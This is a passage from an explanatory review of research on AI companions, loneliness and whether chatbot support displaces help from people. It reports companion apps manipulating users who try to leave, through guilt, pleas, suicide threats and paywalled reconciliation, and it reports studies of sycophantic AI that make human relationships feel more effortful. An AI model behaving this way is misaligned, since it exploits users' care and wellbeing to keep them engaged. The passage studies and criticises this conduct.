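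The effect of helping probably also depends on how much help somebody already gives. The Hong Kong volunteers went from little organised helping to several hours a month and felt less lonely. The breast cancer patients, who already helped a lot, helped somewhat more and did worse. If the first few hours of helping bring most of the benefit, that would explain both results, though the trials differed in too many other ways to prove it. In that case, losing a call for help would matter most to people who rarely get one.

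None of these experiments involved people with addictions, and none lasted for years, as mutual help in AA does. They also all added helping to people's lives, while displacement would remove it. The second half of the Hong Kong trial is the closest anyone has come to observing such a loss. The volunteers' six-month commitment had ended, and most of their gains disappeared.

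## Whether an AI relationship can supply what giving help supplies

Even if giving help does people good, someone who confides in an AI loses nothing if the AI relationship makes up for the missed benefit. An AI might comfort people so well that they don't miss being the helper, or it might present troubles of its own for them to help with. Researchers know much more about the comfort people get from AI than about the effects of caring for one.

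### Texting a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and three colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks:

- texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, with at least one meaningful message a day
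- texting "Sam", a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to act as a supportive friend
- writing a one-sentence journal entry

The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam. Journaling reduced loneliness as much as texting Sam did. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, describes the study as pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance, so they had less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

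Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, about as many as the human pairs did, and felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that in the chat logs Sam showed more empathy and engagement than the human partners did, but students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

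The researchers therefore suspect that Sam's group lacked the chance to give support back. If loneliness depended on how much sympathy people receive, that group should have done best, because the students who texted each other received less sympathy, though they gave more. Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and that exchanging support makes people feel they matter, which is close to Routledge's view.

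### Other explanations for the result

Li and her colleagues randomly assigned students to partners, but they didn't assign anyone to give support. A fellow student differs from a chatbot in many ways, and giving support could be a by-product of another of these differences. People tend to be kinder to someone they are starting to like, so the extra empathy may only be a sign that friendships were forming.

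Pairing students with a person probably led to some friendships that pairing them with Sam, a chatbot, did not. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch after the study and 37% exchanged contact details, while 14% kept chatting with Sam. A new friend can also introduce you to other people. According to Fisher, the researchers suggest that some students might have gained an invitation to a study session or a volleyball team. They also suggest that you can tell from a thoughtful message in exam season that a busy person has made time for you, which you can't tell from a chatbot's message.

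The human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them trust each other. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If not, participants may have found it hard to feel close to Sam, however kind the replies were.

Another possibility is that people value the same words more when they think a person wrote them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI-written text created more closeness than text from real people, but only when readers thought a human had written it. If sympathy counts for more when it comes from a person, the students could have benefited from it even though they received less than Sam's group.

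Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model far less capable than current ones. A better model might not have changed the result, since Sam was already better than the students at expressing empathy. Sam's instructions may have mattered more. They were to listen, validate feelings and not press students to open up. A chatbot with that job has few troubles of its own to mention, which may be why students showed it little empathy. The trial therefore compares a human relationship with one-directional support, and doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot asked for help.

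A second randomized study makes the main result less likely to be a fluke. Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) assigned 297 people to talk to a person, talk to a chatbot or do neither, and found that human conversation reduced loneliness more than the chatbot did. But most of the UBC students were only mildly lonely, and they had thousands of potential friends nearby. Dunn told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable for isolated people, such as elderly adults. The trial is therefore weak evidence about someone in early sobriety whose friends all drink.

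### Relief that doesn't build up

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors measured people's loneliness just before and after they talked to an AI companion, talked to a stranger, watched online videos or did nothing. A single conversation with the companion eased loneliness about as much as one with a stranger, and more than the videos did. In another experiment, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week got some relief from the conversations, but it didn't build up from day to day.

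These findings conflict less with the UBC trial than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. De Freitas and his co-authors asked how lonely people felt at that moment, while the UBC team asked about loneliness more generally. Sam also improved students' mood after each chat, but after two weeks those students were about as lonely as the ones who kept a journal.

De Freitas and his co-authors also compared their companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. They concluded that the companion helped mainly because people felt heard. So people can get short-term relief from loneliness without helping anyone. If giving help matters, it probably matters for something that develops more slowly, such as a person's sense of having a place among other people.

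Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, has a different explanation for why the relief doesn't last. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, quotes him on a French experiment in which people who had personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks ended up lonelier than those who didn't. Epley, who was interpreting other researchers' data, thinks a chatbot can't give people the "sense of being known by another person". Being known is something a person receives, so if he is right, the UBC students could have benefited from their partners without helping them.

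A further trial could separate the two ideas by having one student in each pair do nearly all the confiding and the other nearly all the comforting. The student who confided should end up the less lonely of the two if being known is what reduces loneliness, and the one who comforted should if it is giving back.

### Caring for a chatbot called Vincent

Sam offered care and asked for none. In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tested a chatbot that did the opposite. They recruited 67 people through Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Most were students, and the average age was 25. For two weeks, each participant had a short daily chat on Facebook Messenger with one of two versions of a scripted chatbot named Vincent.

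One version of the chatbot cared for users by leading them through exercises in self-compassion, which means treating your own failings kindly, seeing them as part of being human and keeping painful feelings in proportion. The other version told users about its own problems, which included turning up late to a meeting, forgetting to pay its server fee, lying about why, and receiving a third job rejection. It asked users whether it was being too hard on itself and how to cheer itself up.

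Users went along with it. They told Vincent that everyone makes mistakes, and some came up with solutions suited to a chatbot, such as hacking into a locked folder. They offered practical advice more often than sympathy. One participant became upset when Vincent said it would clear its memory and then stopped replying, and complained afterwards that "You can't go making people worried about a freaking chatbot".

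On a five-point scale, average self-compassion rose from 3.14 to 3.26 among people who cared for the chatbot Vincent, and from 3.14 to 3.18 among people Vincent cared for. These gains did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.45), so they don't establish that caring for a chatbot helps more than being cared for by one. Lee and colleagues concluded that it does because only the larger rise was statistically significant. That rise was small, at 0.2 of a standard deviation. It was significant on the researchers' one-tailed test, which counts only change in the expected direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on a standard two-tailed test.

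The gains were greatest among people who started with low self-compassion, particularly if they cared for Vincent. Lee and colleagues suggest that these people have the most to gain. However, people who score unusually low on a questionnaire tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. The researchers reject that explanation on the grounds that high scorers didn't drop, but the statistics they report for that group point to a slight fall.

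The study also had no group that talked to nobody and no group that cared for a person. Its result therefore only hints that comforting a chatbot might do a little good, and the outcome that improved was not loneliness, depression or sobriety. Lee and colleagues cite other hints, including a study in which children remembered more after teaching a robot, and one in which 15 people with depression criticised themselves less after showing compassion to a character in virtual reality.

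Later work has explored the idea without settling it. In *Where is Vincent?* (Lee, Frank and colleagues, 2022), focus groups discussed the possible effects of caring for a machine. Participants hoped it could teach people to look after themselves and others, and worried that people might confuse a chatbot's "breakdown" with their own. *PlantWhisperer* (2026) repeats the claim that the Vincent who needed care had the greater effect, but applies it to a different kind of design, in which conversational AI helps people look after plants, which really do need water.

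### Companions that claim to need the user

Vincent was a research project with nothing to sell. Companies that profit from engagement with their companion apps have a reason to make the apps display need, whether or not this helps users. De Freitas calls the result caregiving-system capture. In attachment theory, people have one set of motives for seeking comfort when distressed and another for comforting others in distress. A companion that seems hurt when the user tries to leave appeals to both, because the user would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them.

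De Freitas suggests that this could draw people away from one another in a way that other accounts overlook, because people give the AI some of the care they would have given to friends and family. The usual explanations are that a chatbot satisfies people's wish for company or spares them the unpredictability of others. If De Freitas is right, Ana's companion might lead her to help Joyce less, as well as to ask Joyce for less help.

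No one has directly tested whether an AI relationship can supply what giving help supplies. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for their AI will withdraw more from others, even after researchers account for the comfort the AI gives them. Feeling responsible for an AI can't explain all of AI's effects on social life. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time with others, though most had used them mainly for productivity.

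There is better evidence that apps display need. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model play the part of a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps sometimes replied manipulatively:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
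|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37%. Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation, was the exception, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

Not all of these replies appealed to the user's wish to care. The most common kind expressed surprise that the user was leaving so soon, and others tempted the user with a secret or a selfie. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the AI. These replies, which followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps, fit caregiving capture best.

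The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie's reply depended on the group to which the researchers had assigned them:

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time the person stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
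| A plea not to leave, because Jessie existed only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that they hadn't given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of Jessie grabbing their arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did, but the plea of need kept them for the shortest time of the five, and the appeal to curiosity kept them much longer. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, which is evidence against the idea that the replies work by making people feel responsible. Of the people who wrote back after the plea, about half were polite and a fifth objected. In a separate experiment, people who only read the plea were much more inclined to quit the app than people who read a neutral goodbye.

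But these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and De Freitas predicts that a companion's displays of distress will do more to keep people from leaving once they are attached. He and his co-authors compared short and long chats, but the longest lasted 15 minutes, and the only tactic they tested in that comparison was the companion hinting that it had more to say. Their results are therefore weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

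### Users who felt responsible for their companions

The main evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker describe what AI companions said to 16 young adults who were in romantic relationships with them. These appear to be the same 16 people whose views on burdening their friends Chen and Hiniker reported separately. Thirteen also kept diaries, and most of them shared screenshots of their chats, so the researchers could read some of what the companions wrote.

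Several participants went to the AI for comfort and ended up comforting it. A 24-year-old man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. When a 20-year-old woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, he repeatedly asked whether she meant it. She "kept swearing", but he wouldn't believe her. She came to think that an AI companion "may be the one who needs companionship more", because it could feel alive only while its user was talking to it.

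Other appeals were more coercive. When a 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her, and she was afraid to try another AI relationship. A 23-year-old woman's companion blocked her after arguments until she won him back. Making up quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more.

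The study can't show how common this is, because it covered only sixteen people, some of whom had posted publicly about their AI relationships. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. The screenshots do show that companions present themselves as having needs in much more than a line at the end of a conversation, and the interviews show that some users respond as they would to a person. Chen and Hiniker were looking for features that shape these relationships and didn't measure whether caring for the AI made anyone happier or more confident.

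### Whether simulated need helps the user, exploits them, or both

An AI that simulates needing help could plausibly give people some of the benefits of helping. When people told the chatbot Vincent that everyone makes mistakes, they were also reminding themselves, which is the self-persuasion Riessman described. A chatbot could ask for such advice without pretending that anything depended on the answer.

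Gaining confidence from helping a chatbot is harder, because helpers seem to benefit more when they can see that their help worked. The chatbot Vincent thanked people with scripted lines such as "you always make me feel better", whatever they had advised, so its thanks were no evidence that they were good at helping. A sponsor whose newcomer is still sober after a month has some evidence that their help worked, even if other people deserve some of the credit.

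The two sides disagree most about being needed. Some people clearly long for it. De Freitas and his co-authors found a conversation in which Cleverbot, an older chatbot, produced the words "But I need you" and the user answered, "No one's ever needed me." Someone who thinks little is lost could argue that the feeling of being needed is real even if the need is not, and that it is better than never having the feeling.

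The belief that the AI needs them probably both benefits and harms users. Those who hold it may feel important, but they will also find it hard to leave. The woman who swore her love each morning was in that position. Users who remember that nothing depends on them can close the app without guilt, but they have little reason to feel proud of staying. None of these studies measured both effects in the same people, so some users may get the good feeling and still be able to leave easily.

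The kind of need the AI expresses also matters. Vincent's problems were an unpaid bill and a run of job rejections, and the study ended after two weeks. The companions in the interviews mostly expressed a need for attention, which the user can never finish meeting. A sponsor tries to help a newcomer need less help and begin helping others. Helping at a meeting also connects members with one another, while returning to reassure a companion doesn't connect the user with anyone else.

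De Freitas thinks older people may be especially vulnerable to caregiving capture, because many have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after. They might also gain the most from having someone to care for, though the volunteers in the Hong Kong trial phoned real people.

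## Whether AI support takes the place of support from people

Seeming to be needed by an AI companion may be a poor substitute for being needed by Joyce, but that matters to Ana only if she talks to the AI when she would otherwise have talked to Joyce.

Most studies of this question measure whom people say they would rather confide in next time. Some measure how much time people say they spend with others or how lonely they say they feel, and very few measure what people actually do. These measures can give different results, because someone may come to like confiding in AI and still phone a friend as often as before.

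### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with about 1,700 people for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person.

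Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier experience influences later choices.

The paper also gives the number of people in each group who had preferred an AI at the start, which makes the gap look different:

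| Partner in the chat | Preferred an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

People who talked to the AI hardly changed their views, while many who talked to a stranger changed their minds about AI. About five points of the 25-point gap existed before the conversations began. The experiments therefore show more clearly that talking to a person draws people towards people than that talking to an AI draws them away. If the same holds in daily life, an AI confidant would shape habits mainly by replacing conversations in which someone might have found out that talking to a person was fine.

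The participants' ratings support this. Those who talked to a stranger found them much less judgemental than they had expected, as the argument about safety behaviours predicts. But people who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for, while the AI was both more supportive and less judgemental than expected.

Participants made these choices on a questionnaire right after the chat, and nobody checked whom they turned to the next time they were upset. The human they could choose was also a stranger, and someone who would rather tell an AI than a stranger about a miscarriage might still tell her sister first.

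### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, which they ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human:

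| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Preferences moved towards AI among people with personal topics and among those who chose their own topics, but not among those with non-personal topics. Only about a tenth of the conversations on self-chosen topics were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, so a modest amount of confiding may be enough to shift preferences. Only the personal group had a clearly larger fall in willingness to choose a human than the non-personal group, and nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still choose a human.

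Before the trial began, the personal group was 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce among this many people. The gap may have arisen because the researchers analysed only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who kept to the schedule and completed the surveys. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, and the differences between groups remained, but the adjustment may not account for everything that made the groups unlike.

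*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other results from this trial. Both papers draw on the same 981 people, so they don't count as independent evidence. The earlier paper found no significant differences between the assigned conditions in loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

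People who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT for a month became more likely to say they would do so again, but the researchers could not detect that they were lonelier or saw less of others than those who discussed something else. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the comparison could not show whether daily use of any kind reduces contact with people.

### Flattery and the effort of being understood

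*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States. The experiments compared a version of GPT-4o that supported whatever the user thought with a neutral version that laid out several perspectives. Some experiments also included a version that challenged the user.

In the first two experiments, people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close than from an AI. Yet after people discussed a real problem with either a flattering or a neutral version of an AI, those who got the flattering version rated it much higher on both than the others rated the neutral one, though no better at giving information.

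In the third experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the AI versions, then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26). Both effects are small. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked to the flattering AI would feel more "talked out" about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

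That feeling is close to what displacement would require. After closing the app, Ana may no longer feel like going over it all again with Joyce, even if she hasn't decided that an AI is better. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether people went on to have the conversation.

The fourth experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to the flattering, neutral or challenging AI or to no AI at all, and those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. At the end:

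- People with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 of a standard deviation.
- The gap between their inclination to ask close friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.
- They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

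Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people's view of their relationships changed, rather than how much they socialised. They traced part of the drop in satisfaction to people comparing the humans in their lives with the chatbot. People felt clearly better understood by those humans than by the neutral AI, but this gap nearly disappeared with the flattering AI. The flattering AI did not make people feel significantly less understood by others, so the gap seems to have narrowed because they felt better understood by the chatbot.

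Another explanation is that an AI that always takes your side turns you against the person you were complaining about. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. A single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, though twelve such conversations might.

Comparing flattering AI with neutral AI isolates the effect of flattery, so the result applies to flattering AI, not to AI support as a whole. The conversation topics also made the study more likely to find a difference, because participants chose from situations in which they were thinking of doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, where supportive and neutral replies differ most.

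Many people will choose the flattering kind if they can. In the fifth experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but did not say its advice was more useful.

### Turning an AI's warmth up and down

A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with everything. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a particular direction. At the strongest setting, the model was sociable and emotional and tried to build a bond, while at the opposite setting it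 was cold and formal.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics. At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Emotional topics raised that interest by 7.5 points compared with political ones.

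Loneliness and social connectedness did not change together. Kirk and colleagues combined them into one score of social health, and the warm and cold versions differed on it by 0.04 of a standard deviation. The trial was large and the plausible range was -0.02 to 0.10, so warmth itself probably has little effect on how connected people feel after a month.

People also tired of the warm AI while becoming more attached to it. In the first conversation they found it 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth only 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. The researchers compare this to a habit that persists after the pleasure has faded. Ana might likewise keep talking to a chatbot in the evenings after she had stopped enjoying it much, but this doesn't tell us whether the chatbot had replaced time with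 Joyce or time watching television.

Another 1,506 people had a single conversation with an AI and answered questions a month later. Whether the AI was warm or cold had no detectable effect on how much AI companionship they wanted by then. This is a reason to doubt that the effect of the five-minute chats in Shi and colleagues' experiments would last, since those participants answered right after chatting.

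### Replika or word games

The trials above mostly compare one AI with another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, instead compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games such as Wordle. The 183 participants spent at least 10 minutes a day on whichever one the researchers assigned them. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and among the 155 participants who finished, the groups did not differ on a standard measure of social health either.

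After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. The difference was gone by the third week. Chatting with the AI companion might have increased people's desire for company or failed to satisfy it, but we can't tell which from their answers.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 of a standard deviation or more, over twice the size of the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. For security, the researchers also asked the Replika users not to tell the app anything sensitive, which may have ruled out the conversations most likely to matter. And people playing Wordle for ten minutes were also alone with a phone, so if AI harms relationships by using up time, that harm would have appeared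 in both groups.

### Changed preferences without less contact

Put side by side, the experiments show people's preferences changing but not their contact with others:

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on stated preference | Effect on contact or connection with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | A human stranger | More would choose an AI next time | Not measured |
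| Shi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, 28 days | ChatGPT on non-personal topics | More would choose an AI, fewer a human | None detected |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A neutral AI | AI came closer to friends and family as a source of advice | Same time with others, slightly less satisfaction |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | A colder AI | More interest in AI companionship | None detected |
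| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Word games | Not measured | None detected |

The experiments don't settle whether AI support displaces support from people, because they were poorly suited to detecting displacement even if it exists. Participants were paid volunteers who added a short task to their normal lives. If all of that time had come out of time with friends, they would have lost about an hour a week. People who fear displacement can argue that preferences change before behaviour and that a month is too short to see a friendship weaken, while others can argue that a warmer opinion of AI does no harm if people keep calling their friends.

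Removing AI from people who already use it is a better test. People spent more time with others after the two-week trial of giving up AI assistants, which makes that trial the best experimental evidence that AI use displaces contact. But most of them had used AI for productivity, so some of the contact it replaced may have been questions to colleagues rather than the kind of support Ana needs on a bad night.

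### A year of surveys

Longer studies have to rely on people's own choices about whether to use AI. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that at each wave, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

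Repeated surveys let researchers check which change tends to come first. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey used chatbots more for social purposes at the next, four months later. People who increased their use then felt more isolated at the survey after that. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but higher use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

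Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which one wouldn't expect a chatbot to change. That may be right, but the data would look the same if the isolation result were a chance finding on a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Surveying people repeatedly over time also can't rule out a third cause that develops gradually. Suppose Ana's friends move away one after another. She feels isolated in March, starts confiding in a chatbot in May and is lonelier still in September, when the last friend leaves. The surveys would show isolation, then more AI use, then more isolation, even though the chatbot hadn't made her lonelier. Folk and Dunn asked about sudden events, including breakups and moving house, and these did not lead to more chatbot use. A slow loss of friends is harder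 to detect with such questions.

### Character.AI users

Two studies from a Stanford group looked at people who already used Character.AI. The first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*), surveyed 1,131 American adults once. People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using the app. Those who said so scored 0.48 lower on the researchers' wellbeing scale than people who used it mainly for entertainment, productivity or curiosity. The difference was larger among those who used the app more intensively or confided in it more.

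Companionship from the app did not appear to make up for a lack of friends, since having few friends mattered just as much for the wellbeing of people who used the app as a companion as it did for other users. But heavier use in general went with higher wellbeing, so the study does not show that time on the app is bad for people. A single survey also can't show whether using a chatbot for companionship made people unhappy or whether they wanted a companion because they were already unhappy.

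The second study went back to users after about a year and asked about displacement directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The links were modest:

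1. Someone one standard deviation above average in how intensively they used chatbots was 0.17 of a standard deviation below average in time spent with people.
2. Someone one standard deviation lower in time with people was about 0.14 lower in wellbeing.
3. Multiplying the two gives the part of the wellbeing difference that runs through contact with people, which is about 0.02 of a standard deviation.

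A difference of 0.02 is tiny for any one person, though it could add up across millions of users. It also may not reflect displacement. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use, so they can't tell whether contact fell after people started using the app or was already low. The result is consistent with displacement, as they say, but it is equally consistent with people who see few others having more time for Character.AI.

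Users who were happier or more engaged at the start were also less likely to return, so the people who came back weren't typical. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but adjustment can't account for differences they didn't measure.

The follow-up does offer better evidence on how use develops. People who used the app more intensively at first were more likely to use it for companionship and confide in it a year later, whatever their original reason for using it. A user who starts with role-play adventures may end up telling a character about a divorce. That makes it hard to separate people who seek out an AI confidant from people who gradually come to confide in one, and the second group may have had friends to confide in when they began.

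### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examined Reddit posts. The researchers found users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" on a forum about the app and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of these users with people who had behaved and written similarly beforehand, drawn from three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

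Software that classifies text found that loneliness was 63% to 106% more common, in relative terms, in the Replika users' posts afterwards than in each comparison group's. It also found more language about suicidal thoughts. The percentages are large partly because few posts express loneliness. By the researchers' other method, which compares how much each group changed, the extra rise was about half a percentage point.

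Lonely language may not have risen among the Replika users. Their average level hardly changed from one year to the next, while it fell in all three comparison groups. The other people may have recovered from a difficult period while Replika users didn't. Or the matched users, whom the researchers chose because they resembled a lonely group, may have drifted back towards their own average.

The study's design may also have added posts expressing loneliness to the second year. Nobody in the Replika group had written in a Replika forum before their start date, and users explain in these forums that they have lost friends or a partner. Someone who had been lonely for years might first say so there.

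Matching can't account for events that haven't yet shown up in someone's posts either. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, and Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that participants often turned to an AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A bereavement the week before someone downloads Replika would produce sadder posts for a year with or without the app. The method is therefore too weak to support the university's description of the research as one of the first "causal, long-term" examinations of these effects.

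Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that "Over time, people stop reaching out." The interviews give this some support, since participants described withdrawal as well as comfort and practice for difficult conversations. The Reddit data, the closest thing in this research to a record of contact with others, do not support it. Replika users posted about as often, and on about as many days, as matched users who never wrote about AI. They also devoted more of their activity to replying to other people than the matched users did, although they replied less than voice-assistant users. They might still have stopped phoning their friends, which the Reddit data would not show.

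### Loneliness as cause and effect

Lonely people have more reason to talk to an AI, which is a difficulty for every observational study here. Folk and Dunn's surveys support the idea that loneliness leads to AI use on both of their measures, and the Stanford finding about people with few close ties fits it too. The evidence linking AI use to later loneliness comes from the single question about isolation and from comparisons that other causes could explain.

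Loneliness could lead to AI use while AI use also increases loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends take up AI companions, see even less of others and become lonelier. How much harm this would do depends on the strength of each effect. Suppose that each unit of extra loneliness leads to *a* units of extra AI use, and each unit of extra use leads to *b* units of extra loneliness. An event that initially makes someone one unit lonelier then makes them 1 / (1 − *a* × *b*) units lonelier in total. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the total is 1.01, so the circle adds about 1%. If both are 0.5, the total is 1.33, so the circle adds about a third.

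Nobody has measured both links well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. The average links in these studies are weak, which suggests a weak circle for most people. But the links could still be strong for a minority, and nearly all the participants were people willing to join and complete an online study. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be the most at risk.

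### Topic, flattery and existing ties

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what people talked about. In the 28-day trial, talking about anything except personal matters did not change people's preferences. In the British trial, emotional topics raised interest in AI companionship slightly more than a warm manner from the AI did. Studies that combine all kinds of AI use will therefore tend to find smaller effects than studies of people who confide in AI.

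The AI's manner also matters. In the 28-day trial, participants whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, and those whose ChatGPT showed more empathy were less likely to choose a human. These links are weaker evidence than the experiments on flattery, because people who share more of their feelings also draw more sympathy. In the British trial, very warm versions put people off, and moderately warm ones produced the most attachment. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 is not much less warm than those moderately warm versions.

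It is less clear how much existing friendships protect people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of flattering AI were no greater among people with weak social ties, whereas the survey of Character.AI users found a link between having few ties and using the app for companionship. Both findings could hold if having friends affects whether people turn to an AI more than it affects what the AI then does to them. In that case, someone with many friends who starts confiding in a flattering chatbot could still be affected, and would have more conversations with other people to lose.

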